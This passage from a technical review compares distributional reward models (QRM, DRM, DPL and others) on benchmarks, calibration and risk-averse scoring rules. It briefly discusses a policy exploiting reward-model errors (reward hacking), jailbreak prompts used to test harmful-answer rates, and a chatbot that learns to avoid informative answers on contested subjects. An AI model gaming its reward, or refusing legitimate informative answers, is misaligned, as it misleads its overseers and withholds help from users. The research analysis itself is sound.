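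QRM's 0.4-point lead over ArmoRM comes from Chat Hard, since the differences in the other three categories almost cancel. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, so QRM's 1.7-point lead there amounts to about eight pairs. Dorka gives no error bars, but if the two models rank 5% of all pairs differently, the overall gap has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The result is good evidence that predicting percentiles does little or no harm to the single score, but very weak evidence that it improves the score.

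Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting labels better. If the small gain is real, it could also come from how the score is calculated. Averaging the 5th to 95th percentiles gives little weight to extreme ratings, much like a trimmed mean, and this could make the score slightly more accurate even if the judges never really disagreed.

### Later versions on newer benchmarks

Wang and colleagues published a larger comparison in 2026, along with their diffusion reward model (DRM). DRM uses FsfairX, the same frozen Bradley–Terry model as the original QRM. During training, they add random noise to real ratings, and a small network learns to predict the noise from the noisy ratings and the response's features. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps, which gives one possible set of ratings for 19 attributes. DRM does this 32 times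 and averages all the values.

The benchmarks test different things. Most RewardBench 2 questions require a model to pick the best of four responses, so guessing would score about 25%. PPE Preference uses human preferences, while PPE Correctness and JudgeBench use questions with checkable answers. RM-Bench tests whether length and formatting mislead the model, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

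| Model | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 62.9 | 63.1 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 64.3 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 60.6 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 67.7 | 53.2 | 62.3 |
| DRM, trained on ratings | 65.6 | 62.5 | 63.8 | 78.0 | 68.8 | 58.6 | 66.2 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1 8B | 71.8 | 62.2 | 60.7 | 66.6 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.8 |
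| QRM, Llama-3.1 8B v2 | 70.7 | 57.2 | 60.3 | 61.1 | 72.5 | 62.6 | 64.1 |
| QRM, Gemma-2 27B | 76.7 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 53.4 | 65.9 | 57.5 | 60.1 |

The output method isn't the only possible explanation for DRM's lead over QRM. Wang and colleagues write that it is, on the grounds that DRM, ArmoRM and QRM share the same training data and frozen model, but QRM does not share them. According to Dorka's model card, the version that averaged 64.1 uses a Skywork reward model in place of FsfairX, and its gating network was trained on Skywork's preference data. The Gemma version is more than three times as large and also has a Skywork backbone. The original QRM, which uses FsfairX, would have been a much better comparison, but it isn't in the table.

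DRM's lead over QRM also depends on one benchmark, RMB. Without it, the Llama version of QRM averages 64.7 and DRM averages 63.9. DRM's RMB score of 78.0 covers only choices between two responses. On RMB's harder task of picking the best of several, DRM scores 63.8, 14 points lower. For six of the seven baselines with figures for both, the listed RMB score is only 8 or 9 points above the score on the harder task, as we would expect if the baselines' listed scores average the two tasks. If so, DRM's comparable RMB score is about 71, and its overall average is about 65.

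The table allows a fairer test of QRM's method because it includes the Skywork model that the Llama version is built on. Adding the percentiles and gating network lowered the average from 64.8 to 64.1. The score fell by about 5 points on both PPE Preference and RMB, and rose by nearly 8 on RM-Bench. QRM's correction for length may not explain the rise, because ArmoRM uses the same correction and scored 4 points lower on RM-Bench than FsfairX.

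ArmoRM, too, has a lower average than the model it was built on, despite its large lead on the original RewardBench. The Gemma version of QRM has the highest RewardBench 2 score in the table but is barely above chance on PPE Preference, so a good result on one benchmark doesn't reliably carry over to the others.

DRM did better than the reward models ArmoRM and FsfairX when Wang and colleagues used each to train a language model. The language model's score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench rose from 59.4 to 74.8 with DRM, compared with 73.6 with FsfairX and 71.5 with ArmoRM. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, it scored 2.0 with DRM, 1.3 with FsfairX and 1.0 with ArmoRM. These gains are encouraging but small, and they come from DRM's average score, since the training didn't use the spread.

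Training data seem to matter more than whether a model outputs a single score or a distribution. A newer Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, which gives each response a single score, averages 76.9 on the same benchmarks, almost 10 points above the best distributional model. Its makers trained the series on about 26 million preference pairs, whereas DRM learned from 569,000 rated examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DRM doesn't yet match the strongest open models of this kind.

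### How much judges disagree about one response

The accuracy of a learned distribution is best checked against multiple human labels of the same example. HelpSteer2 has three to five ratings of each response, but its developers originally published only combined ratings and left out examples with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual ratings.

Dorka trained the Gemma version of QRM on HelpSteer2. If Dorka used the standard release, the model's percentiles describe how combined ratings vary between similar responses. They would understate how much individual judges differ, because averaging three judges with independent deviations makes the standard deviation 42% smaller than for a single judge.

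Wang and colleagues analysed the individual ratings, which run from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 43% of responses had ratings at least 2 points apart, 28% had ratings in separate clusters, and 24% had both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness were almost the same. In MultiPref, a dataset in which four judges compare each pair of responses, 46% of pairs had some judges who preferred one response and some who preferred the other. Disagreement about harmlessness was much rarer, and 87% of examples had fully consistent labels.

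The ratings clearly show that judges often disagree, but they are weaker evidence that opinions form separate camps. Suppose 6% of judges would rate a response 0, 25% would rate it 1, 38% would rate it 2, 25% would rate it 3 and 6% would rate it 4. Although this distribution has a single peak, three randomly chosen judges will skip a value between their lowest and highest ratings 32% of the time, for example by giving 1, 1 and 3. With so few ratings per response, many of the clusters in HelpSteer2 could be due to chance.

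### How close DRM's distributions come

Wang and colleagues compared DRM's samples for each response with the human ratings of that response. As a baseline, they used the pooled ratings of all responses, which give every response the same distribution. In the table, lower numbers are better.

| Measure of distance | DRM, helpfulness | Pooled ratings, helpfulness | DRM, correctness | Pooled ratings, correctness |
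|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| L1 | 0.907 | 1.012 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

The Wasserstein distance is how far the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The L1 distance is the sum of the differences in the share of judges at each rating. Half of that sum is the share of probability on the wrong ratings, which is about 45% for DRM on helpfulness. Like the L1 distance, the Jensen–Shannon measure compares the shares but doesn't account for how far apart the ratings are.

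Some of this error is unavoidable because the human distributions are based on so few ratings. For the single-peaked example above, even a model that predicted the exact distribution would be 0.61 away from three sampled ratings on the Wasserstein measure and 0.84 away on L1. DRM may therefore be closer to the true distributions than these distances indicate.

DRM beats the pooled ratings on all three measures for helpfulness, but on only one for correctness. Its clearest wins are on the Wasserstein distance, which improves greatly just from centring the distribution in the right place. A model that put the same bell curve around each response's predicted average might do just as well. Wang and colleagues also tested a single bell curve for all responses and a single value, but neither separates the benefit of a better average from that of a better shape.

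DRM's peaks track human disagreement to some extent. For helpfulness, its samples fell into several separate regions of the scale for 37.6% of responses whose human ratings were within 1 point of each other, 55.5% of those with ratings at least 2 points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings.

The signal is weak for any one response, though. Combining these percentages with the share of responses that divide judges gives a response whose learned distribution has several peaks about a 53% chance of having ratings at least 2 points apart, compared with 43% for a response picked at random. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real splits that a small group of judges missed. If half of all judges would give a 1 and half a 4, three judges would give identical ratings a quarter of the time.

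DRM's sampling settings are another reason for caution. At each sampling step, DRM takes the difference between a prediction that uses the response's features and one that ignores them, and multiplies it by 7. Without this multiplication, the samples would follow the distribution that the network learned, but the score on RewardBench 2 would fall from 65.6 to 57.6. Using 100 small steps instead of ten should normally make the sampling more exact, but it lowers the score to 49.4. So the settings that rank responses best are not the ones we would choose to reproduce a distribution faithfully. Wang and colleagues also chose DRM's architecture and training settings by their results on RewardBench 2, not by how well the samples matched human ratings.

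A second version of DRM learns from preferences. Since preference data contain no ratings, Wang and colleagues assign an artificial reward of 0.5 to the preferred response and −0.5 to the rejected one. A response that wins half its comparisons then has two equally common target values, even if every judge considers it average. Peaks in the model's output could therefore reflect wins and losses rather than disagreement, as with preferences coded as 1 and 0. This version averages 65.8 on the benchmarks.

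These distance tests don't include QRM, and Dorka's paper doesn't compare QRM's percentiles with repeated human labels. DRM's partial success therefore isn't evidence that QRM's distributions match human disagreement. The individual HelpSteer2 ratings would suit such a test well, because the later versions of QRM predict the same attributes.

### Can reward models detect contested pairs?

A model could get the exact percentiles wrong and still show which responses divide people. Zhang and colleagues tested this on pairs of responses. They called a pair contested if judges disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. This definition covered 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

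Standard reward models barely distinguish pairs of responses that judges disagree on from pairs they agree on. In one model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 when judges agreed on the better one, 1.34 when each response had judges who strongly preferred it, and 0.86 when most judges called the pair a tie.

Larger models had a similar problem with ties. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 reward model gave its favoured response an average 84% chance of winning when judges agreed, and 76% when most of them saw no difference. A developer who used the size of the gap to find uncontroversial pairs would often be misled.

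Zhang and colleagues then trained models on every judge's label to predict a distribution of rewards. These models distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones better than standard models did, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The 0.16 gain is substantial, and it is more direct evidence for distributional models than any of the benchmark scores.

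Unlike QRM, however, the models could learn from several people's judgments of the same response. The result supports learning a spread when the data contain repeated labels. It is not yet known whether a model can learn the same thing by pooling single ratings of similar responses.

### Quantile regression where the answer can be measured

Researchers can test the estimation method more cleanly in mathematics, because there they can measure the target as precisely as they like. A process reward model scores a partly finished solution, and people often read the score as the chance that a language model continuing from that point will reach the right answer. Researchers can measure that chance by having the language model finish the solution many times and counting how often it succeeds.

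In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) had a language model write eight solutions to each of 500 training problems, then complete every partial solution eight more times. They gave an existing process reward model three outputs, for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success rate, and trained these outputs with the pinball loss.

The existing models were far too optimistic, especially about hard problems. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between predicted and measured success rates. Training reduced the average score across six language models from 0.17 to 0.10 on MATH500, whose problems resemble the training data, and from 0.31 to 0.06 on problems from AIME, a harder competition.

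The AIME result is less impressive than it looks because most attempts at these problems fail, so a model can get a low error by always predicting a low chance of success. For the weakest language model, which solved 0.4% of the problems, the error fell to 0.003. Part of the gain comes from learning how able a particular language model is, which the original scores don't take into account. But simple corrections, such as rescaling all the scores, worked less well, so training probably also taught the model which partial solutions were promising.

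These error figures use only the predicted median, so they don't show whether the 10th and 90th percentiles are accurate. Chance also strongly affects those percentiles when success rates are measured from only eight completions. If every partial solution had a 50% chance of success, the 10th percentile of the measured rates would be 25% and the 90th would be 75%. A perfectly trained model would predict this spread even though the true chances don't vary. More completions would shrink the spread toward zero, whereas more human judges would not remove a real difference of opinion.

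*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) compares quantile regression with a new method based on optimal transport. The optimal transport method learns a function that turns the original scores into a distribution of success rates, given the internal state of the process reward model. The function can only rise with the quantile level, so the percentiles never cross. A developer can also read off any percentile without retraining. The table shows how much each method reduced the average Brier score. Negative numbers mean the method made the predictions worse.

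| Process reward model | Problems | Quantile regression | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | MATH500 | 25% | 44% |
| Qwen | AIME | 47% | 66% |
| ReasonEval | MATH500 | 21% | 18% |
| ReasonEval | AIME | 36% | 44% |
| Shepherd | MATH500 | −16% | 6% |
| Shepherd | AIME | −62% | −52% |

Optimal transport did better in five of the six rows, but the comparison favours it in two ways. Ma and colleagues scored optimal transport on the average of its predicted distribution and quantile regression on its median, and the Brier score is lowest at the average. If 70% of similar partial solutions always fail and 30% always succeed, predicting the median of 0 gives a Brier score of 0.30, while predicting the average of 0.30 gives 0.21. Their quantile regression also uses a single linear layer, while optimal transport uses larger networks with settings chosen separately for each model. The MATH500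 results include problems from the training data, so the AIME results are the better guide.

The average pinball loss across 11 levels is a fairer measure because it tests the percentiles themselves. Compared with quantile regression, optimal transport reduced this loss by 26% to 37% for Qwen and ReasonEval. For Shepherd, the reduction was 28% on MATH500 but only 6% on AIME. These results suggest that a more flexible model can improve on simple linear quantile regression, but how much of the improvement comes from optimal transport itself is less clear.

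Park's results can't settle this, because the two papers report different errors even for the same original scores. For example, one paper reports a Brier score of 0.24 for Qwen's model on MATH500 solutions by the smallest Llama model, while the other reports 0.35.

### The model underneath

Both methods made the Shepherd model's predictions worse on AIME. Ma and colleagues conclude that calibration can't produce meaningful uncertainty estimates if the underlying model's signals are unreliable.

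*RewardUQ* reached a similar conclusion for reward models trained on preferences. It compared four ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. Two were ensembles, one of small networks on top of a shared language model and the other of lightweight adaptations of the whole model. The third used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to vary its predictions, and the fourth used a Bayesian linear layer.

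Each method gave an interval around every reward. The study counted a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses didn't overlap, and ranked methods by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. No method was consistently best. The size of the underlying language model and its earlier training had the largest effect, although the benefit of size levelled off because larger models were more often overconfident.

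Earlier training mattered most for the small-network ensemble and the Bayesian layer, the two methods that keep the language model frozen. They did much better on a Skywork model already trained to predict rewards than on a general-purpose model, where they fell behind the methods that could adapt the language model.

*RewardUQ* didn't test quantile outputs or disagreement between people, so its ranking isn't evidence about QRM's percentiles. But QRM also relies on frozen features, and a linear layer can't separate uncontroversial responses from divisive ones if the features don't distinguish them. Changing the frozen model may therefore improve QRM's percentiles more than changing how it represents the distribution would.

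## What is gained by acting on the lower percentiles or the spread?

Two responses can have the same mean reward even if one divides people and everyone finds the other mediocre. A developer with a learned reward distribution can rank the divisive one lower. The best evidence that this helps comes from DPL, where scoring by a very low quantile roughly halved the rate at which a reward model preferred harmful answers. Other reported gains are small, or researchers measured them with the same reward model they were optimising.

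### Three cautious scores

The simplest rule scores a response by a low quantile, such as Q(0.05). Another rule takes the mean of a utility that punishes low values. Dorka uses

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-e^{-\lambda r}\bigr]$$

where r is a reward drawn from the response's distribution and λ sets the degree of caution. At λ = 1, dropping from 2 to 1 costs 0.23 units of utility, while rising from 2 to 3 adds only 0.09. QRM approximates the mean by applying the function to each of its percentiles and averaging the results. The last rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, which gives μ − kσ.

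The table applies all three rules to ratings from a hundred judges on a scale from 0 to 4. The first two rows are the bland and technical answers about Schrödinger's cat. The table expresses utility as the rating that would have the same utility if all the judges gave it, so that it is on the same scale as the ratings.

| Ratings | Mean | 0.05 quantile | Exponential utility, λ = 1 | Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations |
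|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 40 give 0, 10 give 1, 10 give 3, 40 give 4 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 90 give 2, 10 give 4 | 2.20 | 2 | 2.09 | 1.96 |
| 96 give 4, 4 give 0 | 3.84 | 4 | 2.85 | 3.53 |

Every rule ranks the bland answer above the technical one, although their means are equal. Nobody rates the third response below 2, but subtracting the standard deviation puts it behind the bland answer because unusually high ratings also increase the standard deviation. In the last row, the four judges who gave a 0 don't affect the 0.05 quantile but strongly affect the exponential utility.

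The rules are more alike for a normal distribution. Its 0.01 quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, and the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations is its 34th percentile. The exponential utility ranks responses the same way as Hahami and colleagues' cautious score with β = 1/λ, so here it amounts to subtracting λσ²/2 from the mean.

The exponential utility also needs a meaningful reward scale. Fang and colleagues showed that a Gaussian model trained only on preferences predicts the same choices if all its means and standard deviations double. Doubling never changes how a low quantile or μ − kσ ranks two responses, but it can reverse the ranking by exponential utility. Suppose response A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and response B has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0. At λ = 1, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4. After doubling, A scores 0 and B scores 0.8.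 Exponential utility therefore suits models that learn from ratings or anchors better than models that learn only from comparisons.

### DPL and jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a low quantile on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They collected 187 pairs of answers to such prompts. In each pair, one answer came from ChatGPT and the other from Claude, and only one was harmful. The jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which a reward model scores the harmful answer higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary test pairs in which it scores higher the answer that people found more helpful.

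| Reward model | Training labels | Score | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, normal | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, normal | Both | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
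| DPL, categorical | Both | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

One of the prompts asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The article gets a higher mean reward than a refusal because it is more helpful. It also gets a larger standard deviation, because helpfulness labels favor answers like it and harmlessness labels disfavor them. When DPL models rewards as normal distributions, the refusal has the higher 0.01 quantile if the gap in means is less than 2.33 times the gap in standard deviations. For example, an article with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 would score −1.33, while a refusal with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would score −0.56.

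Scored by a lower quantile, the categorical DPL model made 25 harmful choices, compared with 47 for the standard model, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The normal DPL model made 38, a reduction that could easily be chance. Both DPL models did worse than the standard model when scored by their means, so part of the quantile's benefit is to make up for that. Scoring by the quantile doesn't explain the categorical model's lower helpfulness accuracy, which is the same 66.2% when the model is scored by its mean.

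The training data made the conflict between the two criteria unusually sharp. In the original HH-RLHF dataset, most harmlessness prompts were attempts to elicit bad behaviour, so the prompt usually revealed which criterion applied. To remove this clue, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5's labels matched the original ones 63% of the time when both used the same criterion. A developer whose prompts already reveal the criterion would probably gain less from the low quantile. The test also covers only the reward model's choices between existing answers, and no one trained a chatbot on the cautious score.

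The result may not carry over to QRM, whose quantile averaging hides conflicts between attributes such as helpfulness and safety.

### QRM's training run

Dorka trained two language models, one on QRM's mean and the other on a cautious score, the exponential utility. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, which had already learned to imitate the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. The reinforcement-learning algorithm, RLOO, had the model write two responses per prompt and reinforced each one according to how far its reward exceeded the other's.

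By the end of training, the model trained on the utility had higher 5th to 25th percentiles than the other model and about the same mean. Dorka concludes that it writes fewer responses that people would find very poor or inappropriate.

QRM supplied both the training reward and the percentiles in this comparison. The result therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but a language model can also raise predicted percentiles by exploiting QRM's errors. Ratings from people, or from a reward model not used in training, would have been a much stronger test. The average 5th percentile can also rise without a drop in the number of terrible responses, so those would have to be counted directly.

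Even a real improvement might not come from the learned spread. The exponential utility is steepest at low rewards, so it gives more weight to prompts where both responses score badly. Applying −e^(−λr) to QRM's mean would have a similar effect without using the percentiles. Training a third model that way would have shown how much the percentiles contribute.

Other risk-averse training methods target the worst responses a language model writes, rather than the lowest judgments of a single response. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that maximises the average reward over the worst share of sampled responses, a measure called conditional value at risk. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's safety costs with that of a reference model and lets developers weight the quantiles. It reports less harmful output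 than methods that control only the average cost, with competitive helpfulness. These results support paying attention to tails in general, but the methods don't require a distribution of judgments for each response.

Conditional value at risk could be useful for judgments too. If 96 judges rate a response 4 and four rate it 0, the worst 5% of ratings average 0.8, although the 0.05 quantile is 4. QRM can't calculate this average because it has no percentiles below the 5th.

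### Choosing cautiously and declining to choose

Wang and colleagues picked the best of several responses by scoring each as the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations of their diffusion model's samples. This cautious score beat the plain mean in all nine comparisons, but always by less than 0.4 percentage points. On PPE Correctness, where the model chose among 2 to 32 candidates, the gains were 0.06 to 0.18 points, and the largest amounts to four or five of the benchmark's 2,555 prompts. On RMB, the gains were 0.24 to 0.38 points.

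Such mild caution is unlikely to have changed many choices. The benchmarks are also a poor test of it. PPE Correctness has objectively right answers, so it can't measure whether avoiding divisive responses serves people better.

The same distributions were more useful for deciding when not to choose. Wang and colleagues estimated how often a reward sampled for the runner-up would exceed one sampled for the winner, and discarded the 30% of cases where this was most likely. Accuracy on the remaining cases rose by 1.0 to 6.2 points on PPE's five tasks and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on RMB. On RMB's helpfulness pairs, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1%, which implies that it was about 64% on the discarded pairs.

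These two kinds of gain aren't directly comparable, because discarding cases doesn't increase the number the model gets right, and someone else has to handle the discarded 30%. A standard reward model could also decline to choose when two scores are close, but the experiment doesn't include that simpler rule. The spread clearly helps to identify unreliable choices, but how much it helps beyond the gap between the means is still unknown.

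### Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling

Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (Pan et al., June 2026) uses the spread to set how much a language model learns from each response. The method trains quantile outputs on ratings with the pinball loss, turns them into a range for each response, and gives less weight to responses with wide ranges.

They set the ranges with conformal prediction, a family of methods that calibrates prediction ranges on held-out data. For each held-out response, the method finds the shortest of the K equal-share intervals between quantile outputs, then the shortest run of two neighbouring intervals, and so on until the run contains the actual rating, and it records the number of intervals in that run. With 999 held-out ratings and a target of 90%, m is the 900th smallest of these counts. The range for a new response is the shortest run of m intervals for that response.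 If K is 20, m will be about 18 when the quantiles are accurate and higher when they are overconfident.

The guarantee holds because, if the new rating comes from the same population as the held-out ones, its count is equally likely to take any place among the 1,000. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 900.

This coverage is an average over all responses, so it could be 99% for proofs and 70% for poems. Pan and colleagues also prove a conditional version, in which coverage approaches at least 90% for nearly every response. This version requires the held-out set to grow without limit, the quantile outputs to converge to the true ones, and the single-peak assumption, which ensures that longer ranges always contain shorter ones.

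Their proof of the average guarantee relies on the same nesting of ranges, although they list the single-peak assumption only for the conditional version. Suppose K is 20 and every response divides judges the same way, with half the ratings spread evenly from 1 to 3 and half from 8 to 9. The shortest run of nine intervals is then in the high group, but the shortest run of ten is the whole low group. Nearly all ratings from both groups get a count of ten or less, so m is 10. The range for a new response then runs from 1 to 3 and contains only half the ratings. The shortfall would be much smaller in a dataset where most responses have one peak, but the method is least dependable for the divided responses that motivate distributional models.

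Even when it holds, the guarantee covers the recorded ratings, mistakes included.

The weighting step modifies GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. Pan and colleagues replace it with

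$$\tilde A_i=\frac{S^2}{S^2+N_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{S},\qquad N_i=\left(\frac{\text{width}_i}{1.645}\right)^2$$

where r_i is the predicted median, μ is the group's mean reward and N_i is the estimated noise variance. S² is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise, with a small positive floor. The constant 1.645 applies to 90% ranges.

In their example, four responses answer a request for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer gets a reward of 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords gets 20. The group's mean is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the short answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one 1.66. If the long answer's range is 18 wide and the others' are 4 wide, the new formula cuts the long answer's advantage to 0.26. But the short answer's advantage falls to −0.20, because the formula keeps the mean that the long answer inflated. The weights are always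 positive, so they can't turn a discouraged response into an encouraged one.

The formula also overstates the noise. For a normal distribution, a 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so dividing it by 1.645 gives twice the standard deviation, and therefore four times the variance. If the average noise estimate exceeds the variance of the group's rewards, S² falls to its minimum and the language model learns almost nothing from that prompt.

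Acting on a low quantile steers the language model away from disputed responses, while down-weighting those responses reduces their influence on training, whether their median rewards are high or low.

Pan and colleagues interpret a wide range as a sign that the reward model is uncertain. But the pinball loss also produces wide ranges when judges disagree, even if the model has learned that disagreement accurately. A strange response that exploits the reward model could also get a narrow range. As training changes what the language model writes, its responses stop resembling the held-out data and the guarantee no longer holds. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts of this kind may make the ranges unreliable.

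Their experiments test the reward model but don't include training a language model. The researchers ranked test responses by each method's uncertainty and measured how well the method predicted ratings for the least uncertain half. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling |
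|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The method also had the lowest average errors on all three datasets. Its lead on HelpSteer is small, and each method chose its own half, so R² partly reflects how varied the ratings in that half were. The results are still decent evidence that the ranges identify predictable ratings. According to the abstract, the method also reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of online training to future work.

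### Protection for a minority or a veto for a few?

Suppose 94 judges rate a response 4 and six rate it 0, while all 100 rate an alternative 3. The first response has the higher mean, 3.76, but its 0.05 quantile is 0, so ranking by that quantile favors the alternative. Whether the alternative is the better choice depends on why the six judges gave the first response a 0.

The response might be medical advice that is excellent for most people and dangerous for the 6% with a certain allergy. Choosing by the low quantile rightly favors the alternative here. In a mean, small benefits to many people can outweigh serious harm to a few, and the people harmed may have no other way to influence the score. Dorka adds the practical reason that even occasional bad responses can leave users dissatisfied.

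But the response might instead be an accurate account of evolution that 6% of judges reject. Ranking by the low quantile would still favor the alternative, even if everyone had rated the alternative 1. This rule gives any group of just over 5% a veto, which its members can use deliberately by giving a 0 to whatever they dislike. A chatbot trained on it would learn to avoid informative answers on contested subjects. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proposed the low quantile for DPL, warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

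The six ratings could also be mistakes, in which case the rule protects nobody. Careless labels collect in the lower tail, where a few of them can determine the 5th percentile. Unreliable annotators can matter even away from the tails. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency also leaned in one direction, so collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't cancel it.

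Noise in the preference data is a good reason to check the lower tail, but not to dismiss it. Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreement between annotators on contested pairs to differences in taste rather than mistakes. A filter that removes careless annotators could also remove people who are sincerely undecided.

Acting on a low quantile doesn't always help a minority, even a sincere one. In the college admissions example, including information about the Pell Grant lowers the value of the response by 1 for the 80% of students who are high-income and raises it by 10 for the 20% who are low-income. Suppose that without the information, the high-income students are at 10 and the low-income students are at 0. Including it moves them to 9 and 10, so the 0.05 quantile rises from 0 to 9. If everyone starts at 5 instead, including it moves them to 4 and 15, and the quantile falls from 5 to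 4. Maximizing the quantile then means leaving the information out, which the majority prefers but which hurts the students who need the grant. Both cases produce the same comparisons, so protecting a minority this way requires ratings or anchors that show how badly off people would be.

One way to handle the noise is to estimate each annotator's reliability before looking at the tail. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does this while inferring a true label for each comparison, and reports better alignment on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so the method uses each label's position in the list as a rough substitute. But assuming one true label risks removing the minority preferences that a low quantile is supposed to protect.

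Using a low quantile is easiest to justify when the lower tail reflects something the developer would veto anyway, such as harmfulness in the jailbreak test. The veto objection is much harder to answer on matters of taste. If the dataset records which labels concern safety, a separate safety score is easier to inspect and adjust than a low quantile, but DPL also works when nobody recorded the criterion.

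A developer can also use a low quantile or a wide spread to select responses for human review, without changing the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend such review alongside risk aversion. If the low ratings are misclicks, the reviewer loses a few minutes, whereas in training they would steer the language model away from a good answer.
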